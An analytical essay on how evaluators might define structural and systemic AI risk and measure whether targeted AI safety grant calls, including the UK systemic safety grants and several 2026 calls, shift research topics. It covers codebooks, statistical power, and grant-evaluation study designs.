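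### Three overlapping ideas

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective in 2019, most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a system fails or a person misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked instead whether changing one person's behavior would have made much difference. Stopping a terrorist prevents a drone attack, but if two nuclear powers each fear a first strike, replacing one leader with a more cautious one may barely lower the risk of war.

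They also looked at how existing incentives make AI more dangerous. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian whom it had detected early enough to brake. The accident also had a structural cause. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an overly sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant structure to complement the other two perspectives, so one event could involve all three. Structure works less well as a separate category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post, notes that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to suggest that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. The Uber crash would probably not be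 structural in that sense, since people could reasonably blame Uber.

The British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, chose the term "systemic AI safety". Its first notice about the grant program, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), said that the institute had so far focused on AI models themselves and now wanted research on the systems and infrastructure around them. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to explain the difference. Training a model to make fewer factual errors was out of scope, while helping people trust legitimate content despite those errors was in scope.

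That definition depends on where someone intervenes, not on what causes the harm, so it includes defenses against ordinary accidents and misuse, such as protecting power grids from hackers who use AI. Its horizon is also shorter, because the institute wanted research on the next two to five years. Its examples cover ten sectors, from education to telecommunications, but not defense, so the nuclear problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasized is missing.

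The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Arb Research lists under "Aligned to who?", describes a slower and more permanent harm. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose the means to correct them. A company that replaces its staff to keep up with rivals may be acting sensibly. But many such decisions together could leave humanity with little influence over its future, even if no small group sets out to take control as in a coup.

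| Research topic | Structural risk (2019) | Systemic AI safety (2024) | Gradual disempowerment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes nuclear deterrence less stable | Yes | Not among the examples | No |
| A hospital relies on a faulty AI tool | Only if incentives helped cause it | Yes | No |
| Criminals spread AI-made disinformation | Mostly misuse | Yes | No |
| AI replaces large numbers of workers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people lose influence as a result |

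The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "systemic existential risks", so a search for "systemic" would find it alongside research on hospital software. The search would also find *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a report on multi-agent AI for a project that received money from the German research ministry. An evaluator who credited every use of the word to the British program would wrongly include both the paper and the report.

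### The British grants

The UK government opened the competition on 15 October 2024 with *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The fund was worth £8.5 million, and the first phase was to spend £4 million of it on about 20 grants of up to £200,000 each. According to the AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the competition drew more than 300 applications. External reviewers shortlisted 82 and the institute chose 20, so fewer than 7% succeeded.

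The winners' topics include AI in courts, confidential computing, wearable devices, synthetic data for self-driving cars, and AI incident investigation. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), an AI Safety Institute document for applicants, calls the scope "deliberately broad" and says one goal was to fund groups the institute knew little about or had underestimated.

The same document lists a shared understanding of systemic AI safety, among the grantees "and beyond", as one of the program's main criteria for success. If the institute met that goal, a keyword count could rise only because researchers relabeled their work.

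To see how much the definition matters, suppose that evaluators use these two rules:

- Under the narrow definition, an item counts if it is mainly about how AI changes incentives or institutions, or how incentives and institutions make AI more dangerous.
- Under the broad definition, an item also counts if it is mainly about how society can withstand or adapt to AI, rather than how to make models safer.

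Judging by the titles and the institute's short summaries, seven of the 20 projects might meet the narrow definition. Three are about how AI agents compete and cooperate, two about workers' skills and training, one about local government and one about judicial decisions. The broad definition covers between 17 and 19. One Oxford project is meant to improve how AI systems make hard choices, which sounds like research on models, and two others, one on secure computing and one on agents that operate computers, might or might not fit. Someone who coded the awards by program name would count all 20.

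### What the grants have produced

At least one paper names its grant. *CrediBench* (2025) acknowledges the institute's support for a project on trustworthy information by researchers at Oxford, McGill and Mila. It introduces monthly maps of the web, with the text of each site and the links between sites, for training models to judge which sites are credible. In the December 2024 data, a model that used both text and links classified 83.6% of sites correctly, compared with 72.8% for the best text-only model and 68.9% for the best links-only model.

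*CrediBench* fits the broad definition but not the narrow one. Most of its labeled sites come from lists of phishing and legitimate addresses, and phishing is a clear case of misuse. A model trained only on the misinformation labels classified just 47% of all test sites correctly. The project also looks more like extended work than new work, because Shenyang Huang, one of its leads, had helped write a 2024 benchmark on networks that change over time.

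A second paper, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), probably came from the program. Its topic matches that of Yali Du's award at King's College London. It acknowledges a grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which helped run the competition, but doesn't name the program.

In the main experiment, 512 simulated users each chose one of three language models and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. The models' strategies then played games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to exploit the others. After each round of games, users tended to copy the choices of higher-scoring users. In groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate, and total welfare ended only 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, it ended 57% to 91% of the way.

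The assistants did what their users asked, and users copied what worked, but in large groups almost everyone ended up worse off. This counts as both structural risk under the narrow definition and multi-agent safety, so a codebook that allows only one label would have to leave it out of one area. Du was already an expert on cooperation among AI agents, so this is probably extended work too.

Two other publications match awards by topic, but their link to the grants is less certain. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) is about AI that can work out where someone took a photograph, which is the subject of an award led from Southampton. The other is an Alan Turing Institute report on AI and disinformation during crises, which is also the topic of a Turing award. Sam Stockwell, one of the leads on that award, is quoted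 on the report's recommendations in The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. According to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, the report found AI-enabled information threats in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025.

These publications suggest that the program paid for much useful work, but they are too few to show whether it changed the direction of research. In the two cases where the lead's earlier work is easiest to trace, the publication builds on familiar methods. An evaluator could learn more from the roughly 280 rejected applicants. The institute had said it might use partial randomization in its shortlisting. If it did, some applicants missed out by chance, and their later papers would make a good comparison with those of the winners.

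### Coding three calls from 2026

Three calls from 2026 show how much a funding total can depend on the definition of structural risk. None is titled "structural risk", so a coder has to decide from the contents whether each call counts.

The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call run with Macroscopic Ventures, offered around $10 million for work on how countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada can make AI development safer. Its topics include building leverage, for example through the chip supply chain, and helping the United States and China coordinate. It fits the narrow definition because it is about changing the international incentives around AI. A strict coder might object that many of the dangers it mentions, including biological weapons and misaligned AI, are cases of misuse or accident. The call also mentions unchecked power in the hands of a few,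 so it overlaps with the calls on power concentration.

The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* has three areas under the heading of coordination and accountability:

- "Supercollaboration and decentralized alignment" covers cooperation and mutual monitoring among many agents. It is mainly multi-agent safety, but it fits the broad definition.
- "Human empowerment" covers which decisions people should keep and how to detect oversight that exists only on paper. It fits the narrow definition reasonably well and comes closest to gradual disempowerment.
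- "AI insurance and open governance" covers ways to give AI companies better incentives, such as insurance priced by risk. It clearly fits the narrow definition, since the Uber engineers' problem was one of incentives.

Foresight does not state a total budget. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000, with smaller amounts for the last two areas, so even 30 grants at the maximum would add only $3 million.

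The third call, from Coefficient Giving, is the hardest to code. *Funding Opportunity*, a notice from Arizona State University to its researchers, describes $10 million to $30 million for work on global health and wellbeing in a world that AI has transformed. One topic is how poorer countries can adapt to AI-driven job losses, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have called structural. Others include clinical trial infrastructure and how to set priorities for health spending. The call as a whole is about adapting to AI, so it meets only the broad definition.

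| Call | Money offered | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astralis and Macroscopic | About $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Foresight | No total given | Two of three areas | All three areas |
| Coefficient Giving | $10–30 million | None | $10–30 million |
| Total without Foresight | $20–40 million | $10 million | $20–40 million |

The broad total is two to four times the narrow one. If a coder also decided that the Astralis call was mainly about misuse and accidents, the narrow total would fall to whatever Foresight spends on its two qualifying areas. Both totals count money on offer rather than money awarded. Astralis allows up to eight weeks after its October deadline for final decisions, and Foresight allows about three months.

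The error can be much larger when the definition changes between years. Suppose an evaluator compares the 2026 calls with the British awards, valuing each award at the £200,000 maximum and converting at about $1.30 to the pound. The British total is about $4.9 million under the broad definition (19 awards) and $1.8 million under the narrow one (seven).

| Definition for the British awards | Definition for the 2026 calls | Apparent growth |
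|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 4 to 8 times |
| Narrow | Narrow | 5.5 times |
| Narrow | Broad | 11 to 22 times |
| Broad | Narrow | 2 times |

The awards and calls are the same in every row. Four programs are far too few to measure growth in the whole area, so even the first two rows show only what happens when the definition stays the same.

Coefficient Giving may count its health call as global health spending instead of AI safety. If an evaluator includes the call in the structural-risk total but not in the denominator, the AI safety total, structural risk's share will be too high.

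### One codebook for every year

The remedy is to write one codebook and apply it to both old and new items. Coders shouldn't rely on labels that authors or funders chose at the time, because a 2018 paper on arms races may be just as relevant as a 2026 paper with "structural risk" in its title. Hiding the dates and funders from the coders also helps, because they might otherwise look harder for structural risk in recent papers.

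Simple questions are more reliable than a single choice of category. For each item, a coder could answer yes or no to the following:

1. Is it mainly about incentives or institutions as a source of risk?
2. Is it mainly about how society can withstand or adapt to AI?
3. Does the risk come from interactions among AI systems?
4. Does the harm depend on someone misusing AI?
5. Could people permanently lose influence over their future?

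A paper meets the narrow definition if the answer to question 1 is yes, and the broad definition if the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes. The paper on hundreds of agents gets a yes to questions 1 and 3, while *CrediBench* gets a yes to 2 and 4. Anyone who prefers another definition can calculate a new total from the same answers without rereading the papers.

Since one paper can count in several areas, the areas' shares may add up to more than 100%. This is fine as long as the evaluator counts each paper only once in the total for AI safety. The evaluator should report the results under at least two definitions of structural risk, one narrow and one broad. If structural risk's share rises under both, the choice of definition can't explain the rise, though classification errors still might. If it rises only under the broad definition, the growth is probably in research on adapting to AI.

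One objection to a fixed codebook is that it misses new kinds of work. A codebook based on the examples in the 2019 article would have had entries for nuclear deterrence, monopolies and job losses, but none for AI systems increasingly shaping culture without people. The evaluator would have put a growing body of research on that subject under "other", and might have reported that research on structural risk was stagnating.

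General questions reduce this problem, since research on AI-shaped culture would still get a yes to question 5. The evaluator can also read the "other" items every year and add a question when several of them have something in common. The evaluator then needs to answer the new question for all the earlier items, and should publish the results under the old and new codebooks side by side. If the structural share for 2024 is 3% under the old codebook and 5% under the new one, readers can see that the two extra percentage points came from the revision.

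Recoding can't recover papers that the original search never collected, such as a 2019 article on automation and democracy that nobody counted as AI safety research at the time. Whenever a new question adds a new kind of work to the field, the evaluator has to search the earlier years for it too.

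## A study that could separate funding from other causes

A consistent codebook makes counts from different years comparable, but it can't show why a count rose. To find the cause, an evaluator has to follow everyone who applied to a call, including those the funder rejected, and compare them with similar people who didn't apply. The joint multi-agent call would suit such a study, but a single call is probably so small that it would reveal only large changes of topic. Pooling several calls would make the test much more sensitive.

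### What a $10 million call adds to the paper counts

The cheapest evaluation would compare the number of papers in the target area before and after the call. The joint call will fund about 10 to 33 projects, depending on their size. If each project leads to three papers over two years, the grants will produce about 15 to 50 papers a year.

Suppose researchers publish 2,000 safety papers a year, 60 of them on multi-agent safety. Even if nothing changes, the next year's count will probably not be exactly 60. If papers appear independently of one another, 19 times out of 20 the difference between the two years will be no larger than:

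1.96 × √(60 + 60) ≈ 22 papers

| | 10 grants | 33 grants |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from the grants each year | 15 | 50 |
| Expected count with no background trend | 75 | 110 |
| Probability that the rise stands out from chance | About 30% | About 98% |
| Expected count if the area doubles anyway | 135 | 170 |

If there were no background trend, an evaluator would probably miss the effect of 10 grants, have about an 80% chance of detecting the effect of 21, and almost certainly detect the effect of 33. These estimates assume that nobody would have written the papers without the grants. If half of them would have appeared anyway, 33 grants add only 25 papers a year, and the chance of detecting the effect falls to about 60%. Papers also cluster, since one laboratory may publish five in a good year, so the real variation is larger than the formula implies.

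A background trend that doubles the area would hide both cases. If the count rose from 60 to 170, an evaluator could credit 50 papers to the grants only by knowing that the trend alone would have doubled the count to 120, rather than multiplied it by 2.8. No available measure of the trend is that precise. The four agent keywords that Khanbayov and Kurban tracked grew 4- to 11-fold in a single year. Even if the evaluator knew that the trend was exactly a doubling, the chance variation in the original 60 papers would double too. Only a gap of about 37 papers or more would then stand out, so the effect of 10 grants would still be undetectable.

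Following individuals avoids much of this problem, because a boom in agent research should affect applicants and non-applicants alike.

### What to fix before the results are known

The evaluator should first save a dated list of everyone who applied, ideally before the funder makes its decisions. For the joint call, Schmidt Sciences could still create this list from its files. The list should contain people rather than proposals, because the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners let one researcher submit several. It should also include students and postdocs named in the proposals. Mancuso and Broström followed only lead applicants in their Swedish study and suggested that later work also look at junior co-applicants.

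The next step is to publish the analysis plan, including the codebook, the main measure and the date of the count. An evaluator who chooses among ten measures after seeing the papers could easily find one that makes the call look successful.

The people who code the papers shouldn't know who applied or which words interest the funder. They should also measure words and topics separately, for reasons that a recent study of economists illustrates. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examined economics working papers after the US government discouraged certain terms in federal grant documents. A language model labeled the abstracts by topic without being told which of the discouraged terms they contained. Economists more exposed to federal funding used the listed environmental terms less, but the study found no matching decline in their environmental research. Some of the estimates are imprecise,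 but these economists seem mostly to have renamed the subject, while a keyword count alone would have suggested that they were leaving it. If researchers instead relabeled existing work to fit a funding call, a keyword count would wrongly suggest that they had moved into the funded subject.

### Measuring how far each person moved

Mancuso and Broström calculated similarity from titles and abstracts, then averaged each scientist's scores for every year from five years before the call to five years after it. To find non-applicants, they collected all scientists in Sweden publishing in the same subject categories, typically about 6,000 per call. They matched these to applicants on seniority, publication record, earlier applications and similarity to the call in each of the five previous years.

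The design would need several changes for AI safety. The search should include preprints and workshop papers, because waiting for journals would delay the results by years. Many applicants won't have a five-year publication record, so the evaluator might have to match on two or three years and analyze people with no earlier papers separately. For-profit companies can't lead projects under the joint call, so the non-applicants should come from universities and nonprofits.

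Mancuso and Broström also smoothed each person's scores with a three-year moving average. This reduces noise, but it mixes papers from the year after the call into the score for the year of the call. Keeping the years separate is better when grants last only one or two years.

Similarity scores are easy to calculate, but borrowed vocabulary can distort them, so the coders should also record whether each paper meets the codebook's definition of multi-agent safety. The evaluator can then report how many such papers each person wrote and what share of the person's work they make up.

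### What each comparison identifies

| Comparison | What it estimates | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Winners and rejected applicants | The funding effect | Reviewers pick people who would have moved more or less anyway; rejected applicants find other money |
| Rejected applicants and matched non-applicants | The application effect | Applicants already planned to move; non-applicants also read the call |
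| Winners and matched non-applicants | Both effects together | Any of these problems |
| Applicants to a targeted call and to an open one | The effect of the funder choosing the topic | Different kinds of people apply |

If rejected applicants also move toward the topic, comparing winners with them understates the call's effect. Suppose 300 people apply and 20 win. Suppose also that, because of the call, each winner writes 1.5 more multi-agent papers a year and each rejected applicant writes 0.1 more.

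effect of the whole call = (20 × 1.5) + (280 × 0.1) = 30 + 28 = 58 papers a year

effect found by comparing winners with rejected applicants = 20 × (1.5 − 0.1) = 28 papers a year

The comparison misses more than half of the effect, even though the average rejected applicant writes only one additional paper in ten years.

The application effect is still hard to separate from plans that applicants already had. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that won a grant for work on the statistics of complex trials. The team switched to AI safety when OpenAI released GPT-4, without any call for safety proposals. To identify people who changed direction before they applied, funders could ask applicants when the work began and for their earliest dated notes or code.

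The Swedish foundation sent the stronger proposals, 611 of 1,234, to outside reviewers and screened out the rest. The application effect seemed somewhat larger among those 611. Writing a serious proposal may change people's plans, which would explain the difference, but serious proposals may also come from people who had already decided to work on the topic.

### How small an effect one call could reveal

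Suppose again that similarity to the call runs from 0 to 100, and that the change in people's scores varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between two groups, the evaluator needs it to be at least:

2.8 × 15 × √(1 ÷ size of first group + 1 ÷ size of second group)

With 300 applicants and one matched non-applicant for each rejected applicant, the results are:

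| | 10 awards | 33 awards |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest detectable funding effect | 14 points | 8 points |
| Smallest detectable application effect | 3.5 points | 3.6 points |

The funding effect is hard to detect because there are so few winners, and adding more rejected applicants barely helps. For example, Saygitov (2014), in *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, studied Russian grants for young medical scientists. He compared 24 winners with 125 rejected applicants in one competition, and 22 winners with 19 rejected applicants in another, and found no difference in output. By the formula above, the first comparison would have had a good chance of detecting only a difference of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and the second only one of at least 0.9, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

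Even the application effect could be too small to detect with one call. Mancuso and Broström found that rejected applicants moved closer to the call than non-applicants, by about 0.12 standard deviations of similarity. If that corresponds to 1.8 points here, an evaluator would need about 1,100 rejected applicants to detect it reliably. The Swedish study reached 1,074 rejected applications only by combining 21 calls. Matching each AI safety applicant with ten non-applicants would reduce the number needed to about 600, which would still require two or three calls the size of this example.

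### Applicants near the funding line

One way to deal with selection is a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. If a funder can pay for 20 projects, the 20th and 21st in its ranking are probably about equally good. A large difference in what the two groups do later is then likely due to the funding.

It needs far more people than a randomized trial, because winning and the reviewers' score are so closely linked that their effects are hard to separate. The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives the formula:

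sample needed compared with a trial = 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between winning and the score. The study needs 2.75 times as many people as a trial if the scores follow a bell curve centered on the cutoff, and four times as many if they are evenly spread. Both figures assume that the evaluator uses every applicant and that outcomes rise in a straight line with the score. Most evaluators discard people far from the cutoff. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* found, using data from four education studies, that the sample then has to be 9 to 17 times as large as in a trial.

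A randomized trial with 20 winners and 20 losers could detect a difference of about 13 points on the scale above. With the same 40 people, a design that needs four times the sample to match the trial's precision could detect a difference of about 27 points, and one that needs nine times the sample could detect a difference of about 40. Few researchers would move that far for a grant of a year or two.

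The joint call may not have a single funding cutoff. The funders judge proposals "holistically", and each project may receive money from one or more of them. Schmidt Sciences might still fund a proposal that ARIA ranks just below its own cutoff.

A lottery among proposals of similar quality would be a cleaner test. Reviewers often cannot rank such proposals reliably. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. In one program, the Health Research Council of New Zealand already uses a ballot to choose among the applications that remain after reviewers remove the weak ones. Applicants favor the ballot by about two to one.

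A lottery among all the applicants would leave more of the strong proposals unfunded. Wang compared ways to choose among 10,625 papers that a large machine-learning conference had rejected. The papers with the highest average review scores later received more citations than a random selection would have. A funder should therefore draw lots only among proposals whose scores are too close to rank.

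If a lottery assigns 15 places among 30 proposals, the smallest detectable difference is about 15 points. Pooling six such lotteries would lower it to about 6 points. Even the pooled lotteries would measure only the effect of funding, since everyone in them had applied.

To measure the application effect in the same way, a funder could email the next call to a random half of 2,000 eligible researchers. But if the email raises the share who apply from 5% to 10%, only one recipient in 20 applies because of it. An 8-point shift among those people would change the emailed group's average by 0.4 points, and the smallest difference the evaluator could detect is about 1.9 points. Many researchers in the other half would also hear about the call from colleagues.

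### Where funded researchers came from and whether they stayed

To measure displacement, the evaluator has to list everyone the grants paid for and look up what each person worked on in the two years before. Suppose the grants support 40 people:

- 12 already worked on multi-agent safety.
- 14 worked on other AI safety topics.
- 14 came from outside AI safety, including new students.

Multi-agent safety then gained 28 people, but AI safety as a whole gained 14. Topics such as interpretability may have lost the other 14, unless the groups they left hired replacements. The evaluator should compare the size and output of those groups a year later with those of similar groups that lost nobody. Giving the same survey to rejected applicants' teams would show how many people made such moves without the grant.

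New students have no earlier topic, so the topics of their supervisor's previous students are the best guide to what they would have studied without the grant. If a professor's last five students all worked on interpretability and a sixth, grant-funded student works on collusion among agents, the grant may have displaced some interpretability research, even though nobody changed topic.

Researchers sometimes leave a topic for reasons unrelated to the funder. In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn describes interviews with 21 biomedical researchers, several of whom said institutions had moved malaria researchers to COVID work. Coburn found that changes of direction between the grant and the resulting papers were common, often because of an unexpected result or a failed experiment. The evaluator should therefore ask researchers who moved why they moved and who decided.

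To measure persistence, the evaluator can repeat the count two years after the money ends. For projects that start in early 2027 and last one or two years, that means counting work from 2030 or 2031. The end date may vary, because Schmidt Sciences pays for large projects in one-year installments that depend on progress. The count should cover students and postdocs as well as project leaders.

Some people will have joined companies that publish little, so counting everyone who stopped publishing as having left the topic would bias the result downward. If 24 of the 40 still publish on multi-agent safety, 8 publish on other topics and 8 have stopped publishing, the share who stayed is between 60% and 80%.

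Winning one grant can also help people win another. Williams's *Study*, an article in The Scientist, reported that applicants who narrowly missed an early-career award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who narrowly succeeded, partly because they were less likely to apply for other funding. Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study* reported a similar pattern in a later study that included several funders and countries. Winners of a multi-agent grant may therefore stay with the topic because they won more funding for it. That would be a real effect of the first grant, but the evaluator should report these people separately from those who continued without further money for the topic.

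### Asking applicants what they would otherwise have done

A survey could ask applicants what they would do without the grant, but they have an incentive to tell the funder that its money is essential. Some calls for proposals require applicants to say this. One fund at the AI Security Institute asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", so an applicant who admits to having other funding risks rejection.

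Gratitude may affect answers given after the award. In Manifund's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a member of the research group Timaeus says early support let the group start months sooner, and he thinks the grant helped it win later funding. Manifund thinks Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway. If both are right, the grant mainly changed when the research began. A survey should therefore ask about timing and scale as well as whether the project would have gone ahead.

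Hypothetical questions can remove some of the incentive to flatter. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a large sample of US professors how they would change their research if they received a grant of randomly chosen size and length. No answer would earn them money. Realistic differences in size or length changed the chance of choosing a given strategy, such as riskier projects, by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham concluded that grant design affects who applies more than what recipients do.

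The same method could test targeting. Half of the respondents would imagine a $300,000 grant for any safety topic, the other half would imagine one restricted to multi-agent safety, and all would describe their next project. Myers and Tham's checks would also be useful. They compared reported salaries with public records, and they varied the reward for taking part to estimate how non-respondents might have answered.

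Applicants may not do what they say they would do without a grant, but a study could measure the gap among those who are rejected. Before the funder decides, an independent team could ask all 300 applicants whether they would pursue their project without the grant, and promise that the funder would never see individual answers. Suppose 280 are then rejected. Of the 200 who had said they would drop the project, only 80 do. Of the other 80, who had said they would continue, 20 drop it.

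| Answer before the decision | Rejected applicants | Dropped the project | Winners | Winners who would probably have dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I would drop it" | 200 | 80 (40%) | 14 | 5.6 |
| "I would continue" | 80 | 20 (25%) | 6 | 1.5 |

Going by the winners' answers, 14 of the 20 projects would not have happened without the grants. The correction lowers that number to about 7. Even this may be too high, because the winners' proposals were probably stronger and more likely to attract another funder.

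### Records that only funders have

An outsider can find the winners, their papers and possible non-applicants in public records. Only the funders have the names of rejected applicants, the proposals, the reviewers' scores and the progress reports. Some of these records are very detailed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the fund's recommenders specified how valuable additional money would be for each application. Researchers could use those judgments to identify the applicants who came closest to winning.

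Funders have reasons to keep such records private. The Good Science Project's *Let Unfunded Grant Applications See the Light of Day* proposes that US agencies make abstracts and reviewer scores available by default to American researchers in relevant fields. A reply in *Learning From Grant Applications* (Issues in Science and Technology) objects to full public access because larger laboratories could copy a small team's ideas and pursue them with more money. It does support controlled access for people who study how to improve funding.

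The objection is probably stronger in AI safety than in most sciences. The field is small enough that colleagues could recognize a rejected proposal even with the author's name removed. Some proposals may also describe ways to attack AI systems.

Asking applicants for permission would address the privacy concern but could bias the results. People who kept working on the topic may be more willing to take part than those who gave up, which would make the application effect look too large. Asking on the application form, before anyone knows the outcome, would help. In *Open scientific grant proposals to advance innovation, collaboration, and evidence-based policy*, the Federation of American Scientists suggests something similar for publishing proposals, with applicants able to opt in or out and delay publication.

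A study of changes in topic can be done without publishing any proposals. RoRI's *Funder Data Platform* lets funders securely share data on unsuccessful applications and control who sees it. In one arrangement, the funder helps prepare the data on its own premises and transfers only an anonymized version. For an AI safety call, the funder could match applicants to their papers, remove the names and send the evaluator each person's yearly scores. The published results would contain only group averages. The platform's listed partners include the Swiss, Norwegian and Austrian national funders but no specialist AI safety funder. RoRI has committed to running the platform until the end of 2027, so a study of whether changes in topic last would need a longer agreement.

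The agreement should also protect the evaluator's right to publish. According to the Good Science Project, the few agencies that give access sometimes demand a veto over publication. Funders need the right to remove confidential details, but a veto would let them suppress a finding that their call had no effect.

### What AI safety funders have published

No AI safety funder seems to have published a study that compares winners, rejected applicants and similar non-applicants. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) says that organizations such as Coefficient Giving have a strong record of starting organizations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. This is a grantmaker's judgment, and testing it would require a comparison with people who didn't get the money.

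The closest outside evaluation is older and covers only applicants who received grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, used public information to look up what the fund's early grantees had done, without contacting them. This method can show whether a grantee produced anything, but not what the same person would have done without the grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* presents fictionalized versions of proposals that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. Fictionalizing the proposals protects the applicants' identities but also prevents anyone from following their later work.

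The fund probably has enough applicants for a much better study. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023 and accepted 37.4% of applications, which implies about 550 rejections in 16 months. Some of the applications weren't about AI safety, and most of the projects were the applicants' own ideas, so these data alone couldn't show the effect of a targeted call. But they could provide a response-mode group to compare with the applicants to the joint call.
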